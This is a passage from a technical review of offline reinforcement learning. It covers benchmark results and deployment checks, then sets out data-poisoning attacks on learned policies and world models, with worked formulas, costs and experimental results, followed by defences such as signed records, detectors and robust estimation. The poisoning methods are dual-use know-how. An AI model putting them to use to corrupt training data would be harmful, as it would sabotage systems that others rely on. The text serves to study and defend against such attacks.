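| Half-cheetah, safety limits | 73.6 | 70.2 | 68.6 | 23.7 | 57.8 | −422.4 | 8.7 |

In four of the seven tasks, none of the four model-based methods did as well as the recorded data. One reason, in the half-cheetah task, is that the data contain no violations of the safety limits, so the model can't learn where the limits are, and a policy that crosses them receives a large negative score. In the pipeline and blood-glucose tasks, an action takes effect only after a delay, so the current state doesn't contain everything needed to predict the next one.

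These figures are also favourable because Gao and colleagues considered offline evaluation too unstable to use, so they ran the policies and reported results from the best settings for each method. A user without access to the environment should expect worse results. The averages come from only three training runs, and some results vary greatly between runs.

Newer methods have improved on these results. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports that its method has the best score on four of the seven NeoRL-2 datasets and a higher total than TD3+BC. On NeoRL's running robots, the averages collected in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* range from 28.5 for MOPO to 73.3 for VIPO, a newer model-based method. CQL, which is model-free, averages 56.1. Model-based methods are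 therefore no longer behind on those tasks. But the running robots are the part of NeoRL closest to D4RL, and *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), like earlier studies, uses only that part.

Published performance depends on online tuning, but no single figure measures how much. On D4RL, Lu and colleagues made large gains over MOPO by tuning its key settings. On NeoRL, CQL's advantage over copying disappeared without access to the environment. A published score is therefore better evidence of a method's potential than of the results a user will get.

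### Warning signs

A user can check for signs of some failures without knowing the policy's true value. These checks can give a reason to reject a policy, but passing them doesn't show that the policy is good.

The simplest warning sign is a value estimate above the largest possible return. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can have a value above 100, so a critic's estimate of 130 is wrong in any environment. The usual cause is that the critic learns from its own untrained estimates. The limit must come from knowledge of the task, because a learned reward function can also predict impossible rewards. Estimates below the limit can still be badly wrong.

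It is also a bad sign if simulated return and ensemble disagreement rise together during training, because the policy is then earning its additional reward where the data don't determine what happens next. A real improvement can look the same, but the dataset provides little evidence for it. If the return rises while disagreement stays flat, the improvement is more credible, unless the networks are all wrong in the same way.

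A related check is whether the policy stays close to the data. One can measure the distance from each simulated state and action to the nearest record, then do the same for held-out records. If the policy's distances are much larger, the model's held-out error is a poor guide to its accuracy on the states and actions this policy visits, and off-policy evaluation has few relevant records to use. The failed walking policies in Singh's audit had these larger distances. Distance alone doesn't prove that the model is wrong, since some models extrapolate well.

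A final check is to remove a few records, retrain and see whether the policy changes. Suppose one action succeeded in 700 of 1,000 tries and another in three of four. A learner that compares only the averages picks the second, at 0.75. Without one of its successes, the second action's average falls to 0.67 and the learner picks the first. Removing one success of the first action would change its average by only 0.0003. A choice that depends on a single record may be due to luck, a faulty sensor or deliberate alteration, and one has to examine the record to find out which.

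Removing records at random will often miss the important ones, so it is more informative to remove whole trajectories that pass through states where the new and old policies disagree. Neural networks also change when retrained with a different random seed, so the user should compare the effect of removing records with that of changing the seed.

### Staged deployment

Qin and colleagues observe that in most applications, engineers can train many policies but deploy only one or two, and a new policy is useful only if it performs better than the one already in use. They recommend training offline, validating on separate data and only then testing in the real environment.

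A new policy should be compared with the working policy, not with the average return in the dataset. In one hopper dataset from the 2021 version of NeoRL, the working policy has a return of 2,294, but noise added during data collection lowers the dataset's average to 1,551. A new policy with a return of 1,800 would be 16% above that average but 22% below the working policy it would replace.

Deployment can begin without giving the new policy any control. The existing policy acts, and engineers record what the new one would have done. This shows how often the two disagree and in which states, and specialists can examine the disagreements, but it doesn't show what the new actions would have led to.

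The new policy can then control a small share of cases, with limits on its actions and an automatic return to the working policy if something goes wrong. Both policies should run over the same period, so that a change in the environment isn't mistaken for a difference between them. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, a difference of 5 in average return is twice its standard error only after about 128 episodes of each policy. Rare failures take longer to rule out. After 100 episodes without one, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

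Each stage must also last longer than the delay between an action and its effects, or a harmful policy may pass before the harm appears. If the results are good, the new policy can take over a larger share. Even if they are not, the trial supplies records missing from the original batch, of actions that the working policy never took.

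## How altered data change the learned policy

A policy that depends on a few records also depends on those records being correct. A broken sensor can make them wrong by accident. In data poisoning, someone deliberately alters the training data to change the learned policy. A batch learner treats true and false records alike, and a small alteration in the right place can reverse its policy.

### Accidents and attacks

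Changing every reward in the same direction shifts the average more than random errors of the same size, which partly cancel. Suppose an action has 400 records, and each recorded reward is independently too high or too low by 0.04, with equal probability. The average reward is then typically wrong by 0.04/√400, or 0.002. If somebody instead raises all 400 rewards by 0.04, the average is wrong by 0.04, which is twenty times as much.

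Accidental errors can also all be in the same direction, as when a thermometer always reads two degrees too high. But they are unlikely to affect exactly the records that determine the policy. An attacker can work out which records those are and alter only them.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper on learning from human preferences, sorts earlier attacks by whether the attacker alters the rewards, the learner's actions before they take effect, or the environment's transitions. Altering actions this way requires a learner that is still acting, so with a fixed dataset the attacker can only edit recorded data, such as the reward or the next state. Such edits change the policy itself. Ma and colleagues contrast them with attacks on a finished policy, which use false observations to provoke wrong actions without changing the policy.

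### What one record can do

Suppose the batch contains n records of an action in some state. Raising the reward in one record by x raises the action's average reward by x/n. Changing the next state in one record moves 1/n of the estimated transition probability to the new state. If the new state's value is 10 higher than the old one's and γ = 0.9, the action's estimated value rises by 0.9 × 10/n, which is 2.25 when n = 4 and 0.0225 when n = 400.

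These figures hold the values of the next states fixed. The full effect is larger when the action leads back to the same state, because the error then recurs at every step. In the two-state example, raising the average reward for staying by 0.1 raises the value of staying forever by 1.

If the learner rejects impossible rewards, altering a next state can change an action's estimated value more than altering a reward. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing one of the n rewards recorded for an action in a given state shifts their average by at most 1/n. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, state values range from 0 to 10, so changing one next state can shift the action's estimated value by up to 9/n.

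Changing a next state does not affect the learned policy if the old and new states have the same value. In the two-state example, staying gives a reward of 1 in both states and moving gives 0. Whatever next states an attacker writes into the four records, always staying still gives a reward of 1 at every step in the learned model, and no policy can do better. The attacker therefore cannot reverse this policy by altering only the next states, but can do so by altering the rewards.

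### Rewards that produce a chosen policy

Ma and colleagues worked out the smallest change to the rewards that makes the two-step learner from the opening section adopt an attacker's target policy, π†. That learner counts transitions, averages rewards and plans as if the results were exact. The attacker can poison the data by changing any reward to any number, but he leaves the states and actions alone. He sees the whole batch, knows the learner's algorithm, and knows which transition model the learner will pick if several fit the data equally well.

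Let r⁰ be the list of original rewards and r the list of altered ones. The attacker minimises the size of r − r⁰ subject to three conditions:

R̂(s, a) = average of the altered rewards over the records of a in s

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′))

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

The first condition is the learner's estimate of the rewards. The second is the Bellman equation with the target policy's action in place of the maximum over next actions. This replacement is valid because the third condition makes the target action the best one in every state, by a margin of at least ε. Without a margin, the target policy might only tie with another.

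The size of the change can be measured as the sum of the absolute changes, the square root of the sum of their squares, or the largest single change. The problem is convex under each measure. The transition estimates P̂ don't depend on the rewards, so all three conditions are linear in the unknowns. Every local minimum of a convex problem is a global minimum, so the attacker can find the smallest alteration for the chosen margin.

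### Why every policy is within reach

A solution always exists, whatever the target policy. To prove it, Ma and colleagues run the Bellman equation backwards. Normally the learner starts from rewards and computes Q-values. But one can also choose the Q-values first and solve for the rewards that would produce them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Let Q be ε for the target action in every state and 0 for every other action. Every state then has value ε, so the reward doesn't depend on where an action leads. The Bellman equation gives a reward of (1−γ)ε for the target action and −γε for the others. An attacker who writes these rewards into the dataset makes the learner adopt the target policy.

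With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the rewards are 0.1 and −0.9. Adding 0.9 to every reward changes them to 1 and 0, raises all Q-values by 9, and leaves the policy unchanged. So the attack can succeed even if the learner accepts only rewards between 0 and 1. The proof requires that the attacker can alter every record and that the batch contains every state-action pair at least once.

### What the attack costs

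Replacing every reward is rarely the cheapest method. Ma and colleagues bound the cost of the cheapest one by how far the target policy is from being optimal on the clean data. Let Q⁰ be the Q-values that the learner would compute from the clean batch. In each state, take the highest Q⁰ among the other actions, subtract Q⁰ for the target action and add ε. Let Δ be the largest result over all states, or 0 if none is positive. If T is the number of records and n the number for the rarest state-action pair, then the cost, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, satisfies

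½(1−γ)Δ√n ≤ cost ≤ ½(1+γ)Δ√T

The upper bound comes from an attack that raises the Q-value of every target action by Δ/2 and lowers all the others by Δ/2. This closes the gap in every state and changes no reward by more than ½(1+γ)Δ.

The lower bound comes from the state with the largest gap, where either the target action's Q-value must rise by at least Δ/2 or its rival's must fall by at least that much. If no average reward changes by more than x, no Q-value changes by more than x/(1−γ), because a reward can recur at every step. Some average reward must therefore change by at least ½(1−γ)Δ. If that average is over n records, the total size of the attack must be at least √n times that amount.

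In the four-record example, staying is worth 10 and moving 9. Suppose the attacker wants the learner to move in both states, with a margin of 1. Then Δ = 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, and the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. The cheapest attack swaps the rewards:

| Record | State s | Action a | Original reward | Altered reward | Next state s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | A | stay | 1 | 0 | A |
| second | A | move | 0 | 1 | B |
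| third | B | stay | 1 | 0 | B |
| fourth | B | move | 0 | 1 | A |

Each of the four rewards changes by 1, so the Euclidean size of the alteration is √4 = 2. The learner now estimates the value of moving at 10 and of staying at 9, so it moves at every step and earns no reward. Its predicted return is still 10, as it was with the clean data, so the prediction doesn't reveal the problem.

Half of that cost comes from the margin. With ε = 0.01, the attacker needs only to lower the rewards for staying to 0.495 and raise those for moving to 0.505 to produce the same learned policy, at a cost of 1.01.

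If the batch contained each record 100 times, the smallest attack with a margin of 1 would have size 20 instead of 2, but each reward would still change by 1. More data therefore give little protection against an attacker who can rewrite the whole file, but they help against one who can change only a limited number of records.

### Direction matters more than size

The size of an alteration doesn't predict how much harm it does. Reward shaping, for example, deliberately changes rewards to speed up learning but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ma and colleagues apply it to the same four records, lowering every reward by 1. This change has size 2, as do the attack and the sensor fault from the opening section, which recorded a single reward as 2 instead of 0.

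| Alteration of size 2 | Learned policy | True value from A |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping: every reward falls by 1 | Stay in both states | 10 |
| Sensor fault: moving from A appears to pay 2 | Move from A, stay in B | 9 |
| Attack: the rewards swap | Move in both states | 0 |

### From a single reward to a different route

The four-record attack is large, since its change to the rewards has size 2 and the original rewards have size √2. In larger problems, Ma and colleagues found attacks that make much smaller changes.

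In one grid world, a learner pays 1 to enter an ordinary cell and 10 to enter a grey one, and earns 2 for reaching the goal. The target was a shorter route that crosses two grey cells. In another, every step costs 1, a nearby goal pays 1 and a distant one pays 2, and the target was the distant goal. Both attacks succeeded:

| Problem | Cost of the attack | Size of the original rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
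| Route across grey cells | 2.64 | 21.61 | 12% |
| Distant goal | 0.38 | 11.09 | 3.4% |
| Vehicle | 0.73 | 112.94 | 0.6% |

In the grid worlds, the attack changed rewards near the start most, because they contribute most to the values that determine the route. The learner had only one record of each state-action pair, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

Measuring an attack's size by the sum of absolute changes favours attacks that alter few records. To make the learner take the route across grey cells, the smallest such attack altered a single reward. Once the learner reaches the goal, it stays there and normally earns nothing more. The attack raised the reward for one action at the goal from 0 to 3.27, which the learner can collect repeatedly. At γ = 0.9, for example, that would be worth 32.7 on arrival, and each step of delay would reduce its present value by 10%. The learner therefore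 takes the faster route to the goal despite its two penalties, even though all the records along that route are still correct. In the other grid world, the attack altered the rewards of 12 of the 124 state-action pairs.

The vehicle example is a linear control problem. The state is the vehicle's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the action is a force. The learner fits a linear model and a quadratic cost to 400 steps of random driving, then computes the best controller. With clean data, the controller drives the vehicle to (0, 0). The attacker wanted it to stop near (0, 1) instead.

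The controller learned from the altered data responds to position and velocity almost exactly as the original does, but it adds a constant force along the second axis. Both controllers push back along that axis with a force of about 1.35 per unit of distance from zero. The added force is also 1.35, so the altered controller's force is zero at 1 instead of 0. The typical change to a reward was under 0.04, compared with a typical reward size of 5.6 in this batch. Another attack, designed to alter few records, changed only 10 of the 400 rewards and was equally effective.

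Linear models did well against chance errors because every record helps to estimate the same few coefficients. The same property lets the attacker shift those coefficients by changing each record in the batch only slightly. However, the linear form limits the policies the attacker can produce. A table of Q-values can represent any policy, but the vehicle's controller is always a linear function of the state, and the attacker can produce only controllers that are optimal for some quadratic cost.

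All of these experiments are small simulations with a learner that treats its estimates as correct. They show that a fully informed attacker can control such a learner with small changes to the data, but not how much an attacker could achieve with partial knowledge or against a large neural network.

### Poisoning a world model

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked large neural models by altering next states instead of rewards. They considered a developer who trains a world model on a large general dataset and then fine-tunes it from time to time on data from robots in use. An attacker who can write to the stream of new data doesn't need access to the original dataset or the finished model.

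This attacker has a harder task than one who edits a table of rewards. A planner recomputes its actions from the model, so the attacker has to introduce model errors that make the planner choose bad actions. Even if the attacker knows which policy would do the most harm, there may be no model close to the true dynamics that makes the planner adopt it. Hu and colleagues therefore first search for a harmful model, one that predicts nearly as well as the clean model but leads to low returns. They then look for altered next states that make ordinary fine-tuning move the clean model towards the harmful one.

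The main experiments used TD-MPC2. At each step, this agent uses its model to compare 512 action sequences over the next three steps, and a learned value function to estimate the return after that. The researchers pretrained the model on a million clean transitions and fine-tuned it on 5,000, of which they had altered 10%. The altered transitions were thus only 0.05% of the model's training data.

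The table gives returns for six of the twelve simulated tasks, averaged over ten runs. The control column comes from the same procedure aimed at a randomly distorted model instead of a harmful one. Model error is the average one-step prediction error as a share of the size of the next state.

| Task | Clean data | Control | Attack | Model error, clean | Model error, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
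| Dog, running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| Humanoid, walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 9.2% | 11.0% |
| Cheetah, running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Robot arm, soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| Robot arm, pushing | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 8.0% | 17.1% |
| Robot arm, stacking cubes | 170 | 137 | 141 | 4.4% | 7.7% |

The attack reduced return by 25% on the dog task but by only 4% on the cheetah task. Across all 12 tasks, the average loss was 13% for the attack and 7% for the control. In pushing and stacking, the control reduced return at least as much as the attack did, so searching for a harmful model doesn't always do more damage than the control.

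The average prediction error is a poor guide to how much the return falls. The dog's return fell by a quarter although its model became only slightly less accurate, while the return on the pushing task fell by 8% although its model's error more than doubled. Lambert and colleagues also found that accuracy and reward were only loosely related when they altered a cart-pole model directly.

Limited control over the data weakened the attack. When Hu and colleagues directly replaced the victim's model with the harmful one, the dog's return fell to 270 and the cheetah's to 389. Altering 500 transitions moved the victim's cheetah model only a small part of the way towards the harmful one. The main settings also favoured alterations that are hard to detect over those that do the most damage.

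### More altered records, longer plans

Further tests on the walking humanoid used other settings, so their returns aren't comparable with those in the table. The return fell from 866 with clean data to 844 when 1% of the fine-tuning records were altered, 739 at 5%, 521 at 10% and 242 at 30%. Adding clean records weakened the attack but didn't eliminate its effect. With 500 altered transitions among 25,000 instead of 5,000, the return was 679.

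Another test varied how far ahead the agent planned, with 1,024 candidate sequences at each step:

| Steps planned ahead | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 875 | 656 |
| 6 | 812 | 87 |
| 9 | 385 | 75 |

Planning six steps ahead instead of three hardly affected the agent with the clean model, but the agent with the poisoned model lost almost all of its return. This would be expected if each wrong prediction becomes the starting point for the next. Returns varied widely across the ten episodes run for each setting, but the difference between 812 and 87 is too large for that variation to explain. At nine steps, the clean model is also too inaccurate.

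### How much the attacker has to know

The results depend on the attacker knowing the architecture of the victim's model, its weights before fine-tuning and the loss the developer will use. The attacker must also be able to run a clean copy of the environment to collect reference data (50,000 transitions in these experiments). Hu and colleagues present this as a worst case, and it is realistic mainly for models whose weights are public.

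In most of the experiments, the attacker alters the model's internal encoding of the next state rather than the sensor readings. In a real pipeline that stores camera images, the attacker would have to find an image that produces the desired encoding.

A preliminary test relaxed some of these assumptions. The researchers used a model trained only on the soccer task to produce altered observations, then fine-tuned a different model, trained on many tasks, on them. Its return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 on pushing. The standard deviations were between 382 and 692, so this is weak evidence. Altering 15% of the data for DINO-WM, a world model that works from images, reduced the success rate in a pushing task from 92% to 77%.

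A stored trajectory contains each intermediate state twice, as the next state of one record and the starting state of the following one. The main attack changes only the next-state copy. A version that changed both copies, so that consecutive records still agreed, altered 5% of the transitions and reduced the walking humanoid's return to 784, compared with 868 for the clean model in the main experiments.

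### Attacks on learners without a model

Two papers from 2025 report larger losses for model-free learners. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) attack the parts of the dataset where coverage is thinnest. They find short, rare sequences of behaviour and alter them slightly to resemble common ones. The learner then has even fewer examples of what to do in unusual situations.

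In one study, an attacker altered 1% of the data, changing states and actions by no more than about 5% of their size. Returns fell by 83%, averaged over four learning methods, three simulated robots and a driving simulator. They fell by 90% when the attacker could also train an agent on the clean data and use its internal features to group similar behaviour. The return of conservative Q-learning on the walker dropped from 3,132 to 438. An attacker with access to only 1% of the data still reduced it to 952.

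Zhou and colleagues explain these losses with a bound on the error in Q-values. The bound raises the coverage ratio C to the power of the sequence's length, so C = 2 and five steps give a factor of 32. This explanation is weaker than the experiments. The bound they start from contains C only once and already covers every state-action pair that the policy visits. Also, an upper bound that grows exponentially doesn't show that the error itself grows exponentially.

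The results also point to a cause besides Q-values. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions and uses no Q-values, fell from 744 to 107 on the walker. Deleting the rare sequences did less harm than altering them, so the harm came from what the false records contained as well as from the loss of the true ones.

The loss for behaviour cloning is surprisingly large. If the changes were spread evenly, altering 1% of the actions by 5% would shift the average action by only 0.05%. The loss may be so large because the rare records show how to recover from a stumble, and a walker that can't recover falls and loses the rest of the episode. The result needs independent confirmation before anybody relies on its size.

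Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of altering data from the effect of choosing the alterations well. They concentrate the changes on records where the learner's Q-value is furthest from its target, because those records influence training most. The table shows the walker's returns in the setting that did the most damage:

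| Learner | Clean data | Random noise | Random records, harmful direction | Chosen records, harmful direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 1,653 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 1,524 | 411 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,197 |

Random noise reduced conservative Q-learning's return by 15%, while the chosen alterations reduced it by 82%. This is the clearest measurement of how much more harm an attack does than a fault. Tests with random noise, the usual way to check that a learner is robust, would have missed most of that harm.

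Implicit Q-learning lost only a third of its return. It never evaluates actions that are missing from the data, which may have protected it, but Qiu and colleagues don't test this. It also had the lowest return on clean data. Qiu and colleagues claim that their method always does the most damage, but their results include one exception, where an older attack reduced conservative Q-learning's return to 859 and theirs reduced it to 924.

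### What comes from the batch and what from the model

None of these studies compares a model-based and a model-free learner trained on the same altered data. The larger losses in the 2025 papers don't show that model-free learners are more vulnerable, because the tasks, alterations and attackers' aims all differ, and the world model's training data included a million clean transitions. It is therefore unclear how much of the weakness comes from planning in a model.

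Every batch learner lacks corrective experience, but further experience alone would not always undo an attack. Suppose an online learner starts with the four altered records and always takes the action that looks best. Each move earns 0, so its average reward for moving falls from 1 to ½, then to ⅓, and so on. The average never reaches 0, which is what the altered records give for staying, so the learner keeps moving forever. Staying once in A would earn 1 and raise the average for staying there to ½, and the learner would soon prefer it. The attack works against a learner that never tries the action whose rewards it lowered, and this includes offline learners because they can't try actions at all.

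A false record does more harm where the dataset has few other records of similar states and actions, whether the learner uses it to estimate a transition or to update a Q-value.

A batch learner's policy is a fixed function of the data, apart from random choices in training, so an attacker who knows the algorithm can run it and test each alteration before making it. An attacker facing an online learner would have to allow for data that don't exist yet. Random starting weights make a neural network less predictable than a table, but Hu and colleagues report losses averaged over ten random seeds, so the attack did not depend on guessing the seed.

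Model-free and model-based learners both carry small errors through many steps, because they pass incorrect value estimates back to earlier states. In a planner with a learned model, a false transition also puts the rollout in the wrong state, so the planner may choose its next actions for a situation that will never arise.

The planner's search makes this worse. In the driving example, an attacker could route every trip over the ice by altering only the 1% of records that come from icy roads, without guessing which routes the drivers will need. A model-free learner also prefers actions with inflated values, but a planner can combine a few false transitions with true ones into plans that appear nowhere in the batch.

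Users can also reuse a transition model for a new task. If they supply a new reward function, false rewards in the old data no longer matter, but false next states remain in the model and affect whatever they plan with it. The drop on the pushing task, after an attack prepared with a soccer model, is a first sign that such damage can spread between tasks.

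## Protecting the learner against altered data

A false transition stays in the learned model until someone finds the record, removes it and refits the model, so it is best to keep false records out of the dataset. Nearly all later defences depend on a limit on how much of the data an attacker could have changed, and the main way to set that limit is to control who can write to the dataset.

### Who can write to the dataset

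Hu and colleagues write that an attacker might reach a stream of new training data by compromising the logging software, by compromising the service that collects the logs, or as an insider with permission to edit them. Ordinary security measures help against all three. A developer can restrict write access, keep a copy that nobody can overwrite, and have each robot sign its records cryptographically as it makes them, so that any later edit invalidates the signature.

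A signature is useful only if the recording was accurate, since a robot with a tampered sensor will sign false readings. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish attacks during data collection from attacks on the finished dataset. They count altered trajectories for attacks during collection, because one false step can change everything that follows in the trajectory. For attacks on the finished dataset they count altered transitions, because an edit changes only the records the attacker touches.

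With access control, designers can also calculate the largest share of the data an attacker could falsify. If each of 50 robots supplies 2% of the data and signs it with its own key, an attacker who takes over one robot can falsify at most 2% of the records. If all the robots send unsigned data through one logging service, an attacker who takes over that service could falsify all the records.

### Screening the records

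The next defence is to look for suspicious records before training. Hu and colleagues tested a sequential detector on their own attack. The detector uses a trusted reference model to predict each next state and measures the prediction error x. It then keeps a running score S for the trajectory:

S ← max(0, S + x − m − κ)

Here m is the median error on clean data and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. If m = 0.30 and κ = 0.05, ten consecutive errors of 0.40 raise the score from 0 to 0.5, even if a single error of 0.40 would be unremarkable. The detector flags a trajectory if its highest score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set to flag about 5% of clean trajectories.

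The table shows how well this worked on crude and subtle alterations. The AUC is the probability that an altered trajectory gets a higher score than a clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Task and alteration | AUC | Altered trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, crude | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Pushing, subtle | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Walking humanoid, crude | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
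| Walking humanoid, subtle | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

The humanoid figures are rough because they come from only ten clean and ten altered trajectories, compared with 50 of each for the pushing task. Against subtle alterations, the detector did hardly better than chance on either task.

Even the best result in the table would leave a lot of work for a human reviewer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pushing trajectories are altered. The detector flags 40 of them if the alterations are crude, but only 8 if they are subtle, missing the other 92. In both cases, it also flags 54 clean trajectories.

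This kind of screening requires an accurate model and some clean trajectories for setting the threshold, and a developer fitting a first model to an untrusted batch has neither. The detector also flags any data the model predicts poorly, whether or not someone altered it. The first unaltered records from icy roads would probably be flagged, and deleting them would remove data the learner lacks.

### Trimming and robust estimation

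Robust fitting is meant to limit the influence of false records without first identifying them. Suppose an action has 100 recorded rewards of about 0.5, and an attacker changes five of them to 1,000. The average rises to about 50, but the median stays near 0.5. A learner that uses the median, or drops the most extreme values before averaging, is hardly affected.

This works because the false values are extreme. But if 100 rewards are each either 0 or 1 and the attacker changes five 0s to 1s, none of the five looks unusual. The average rises by 0.05, and no estimation method can detect the error from the rewards alone.

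Hu and colleagues tested a trimming method that discards the 20% of transitions with the highest prediction error and trains on the rest. In the test where the attack had cut the walking humanoid's return to 521, trimming cut it further, to 183. Returns varied widely between episodes, so the size of this drop is uncertain, but trimming clearly did not restore performance. Under a simpler version of the attack, the return was also lower with trimming (599) than without it (727).

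Trimming by prediction error relies on false records fitting the model worse than true ones. It can also remove useful data when no records are false. If trips on icy roads make up 1% of a driving dataset and the model predicts them badly, discarding the 20% of trips with the largest errors could remove every icy trip.

Hu and colleagues tested only a few standard defences with fixed rules, and none that adapt to the attack. They say that stronger detectors, or detectors built for a particular deployment, might succeed.

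### Limits on what any learner can recover

Some of the difficulty would remain even with the best possible estimator. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who sees the whole batch and replaces a share ε of the records with whatever he likes. They assume that transition probabilities and average rewards are linear functions of d known features. For tasks of H steps, they prove that every learner has a worst-case loss of at least order

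dHε

In the tabular case, d is the number of state-action pairs. If d is 20, the rarest pair makes up at most 5% of the records. An attacker who controls 1% of the batch can target only that pair and alter at least a fifth of its data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can raise the pair's average reward by 0.2.

Suppose one action's average reward in the dataset is 0.1 higher than another's. If the records are unaltered, the first action is better by 0.1. If an attacker raised its average by 0.2, it is worse by 0.1. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so whichever action it picks is wrong in one of them. If the same choice comes up at each of 100 steps, the mistake lowers the total reward by 10.

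With 100 state-action pairs, the attacker could replace every record of the rarest one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no useful guarantee is possible once d reaches 1/ε. Ordinary robust regression does not have this problem, because its error need not grow with the number of dimensions. A reinforcement learner must estimate something separate for each pair, and the attacker can concentrate all the changes on one of them. The bound holds even if the attacker changes only rewards, and even if the learner chose how often to record each pair before knowing the environment.

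The number of records does not appear in the lower bound. If the batch grows tenfold and the attacker still controls 1% of it, he also has ten times as many false records to put in the rarest state-action pair. The guarantee for Zhang and colleagues' algorithm has the same limit. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and estimates Q-values by robust regression. When the data cover all the features, its loss is bounded by a sampling term that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of records, plus a corruption term of order H³ε/ξ that does not shrink. In a table, ξ is the share of the rarest pair. This upper bound is uninformative if ε exceeds ξ, and for long tasks it is well above the lower bound.

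More data do help if the attacker can alter only a fixed number of records, because ε then falls as the batch grows. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) states its result in terms of the total corruption ζ over n episodes. For linear problems, corruption adds a loss of order ζd/n, which matches the known lower bound. Ten times as many episodes with the same total corruption would cut the added loss to a tenth. The method gives less weight to records about which the learner is uncertain, and requires the data to cover only one good policy.

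*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) comes closest to the learner studied here. Its algorithm fits a transition model by maximum likelihood and plans in it pessimistically. The loss due to corruption is again proportional to total corruption divided by the number of trajectories, and the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of H in the linear case. The guarantee requires data that cover the whole problem, which a fixed dataset seldom provides. MOReL and VI-LCB both had guarantees earlier, although the paper calls its algorithm the first model-based offline method with a proven guarantee, even for clean data.

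### What the learner has to know about the attacker

Zhang and colleagues' learner works without a value for ε when the data cover everything, provided that its regression method doesn't require one either. With incomplete coverage, the learner must be given ε or a close upper limit on it. They show why using an example with two actions to choose between.

Suppose a batch has 100,000 records. A familiar action succeeded in half of its 98,000 tries, and a rare one in 1,500 of its 2,000 tries. There are two explanations:

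- The records are honest, and the rare action succeeds 75% of the time.
- The rare action succeeds 25% of the time, and an attacker changed 1,000 of its failures into successes.

In the second case, he altered only 1% of the batch. A learner that treats the records as accurate picks the rare action, and loses 0.25 per choice if they were altered. Half of the rare action's records could be false under 1% corruption, so a learner that allows for this picks the familiar action and loses 0.25 per choice if the records are accurate. A batch a hundred times as large, with the same proportions, would not show whether the records had been altered.

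Zhang and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. For any learner that is sure to find the best policy given enough clean data, there is some environment in which an attacker who can alter a share ε of the data can make the learner lose half the available reward, however small ε is. The attacker needs only an action so rare that he can falsify every record of it.

An online learner could try both actions equally often. An attacker who controlled 1% of the new records could then move either average by at most 0.02. The offline learner instead needs outside information about the attacker, such as the 2% limit for one compromised robot. Setting the limit too low leaves the learner vulnerable to attack, and setting it too high makes the learner ignore good but uncommon actions.

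### Whether pessimism helps

Ordinary pessimism protects against missing data and gives some protection against a small number of false records. In the earlier example, one action succeeded in 700 of 1,000 tries and had a lower bound of 0.66. Suppose an attacker wants the learner to choose a different action, one with no true records. Under certainty equivalence, one false success is enough, because it makes the estimated success rate 1. A learner that subtracts the confidence width chooses that action only after 14 false successes.

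With 1,000 false successes, the width shrinks to 0.04 and the lower bound rises to 0.96. The penalty almost vanishes for an action that nobody has tried, because the width depends on the number of records and the learner treats every record as true.

Pessimism also makes it easier for an attacker to hide a good action. Suppose the second action has 14 genuine successes and no failures, just enough for the pessimistic learner to choose it. If an attacker deletes one of those records, the pessimistic learner goes back to the action that succeeds 70% of the time. The certainty-equivalent learner would still choose the second action.

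The learner can increase the penalty to allow for false records if it has an upper limit on how many there are. If at most 14 records are false, it can subtract a further 14/n from each average. This lowers the well-tried action's bound only from 0.66 to 0.65, but gives an untried action with 14 false successes a bound below 0. That action would need 69 successes and no failures before the learner chose it, and at least 55 of those successes would have to be genuine.

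Zhang and colleagues use a more general penalty of this kind. In the tabular case, its corruption term is of order H√(ε/b), where b is the state-action pair's share of the batch. For ε = 1%, √(ε/b) is 0.5 for a pair with 4% of the records and 0.125 for one with 64%. The term does not shrink as the batch grows. Their guarantee is also loose, since it grows with √ε, which at 1% is ten times as large as ε. Ye and Yang's bound removes the square root but still requires the learner to know the total corruption.

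Neural-network penalties have a similar weakness. Networks trained on the same consistent set of false records will probably agree about them, so their disagreement is a poor sign of altered data. Pessimistic learners without a model can also be very vulnerable, as conservative Q-learning was in Qiu and colleagues' attack, although that experiment did not isolate the effect of pessimism.

### Partition and vote

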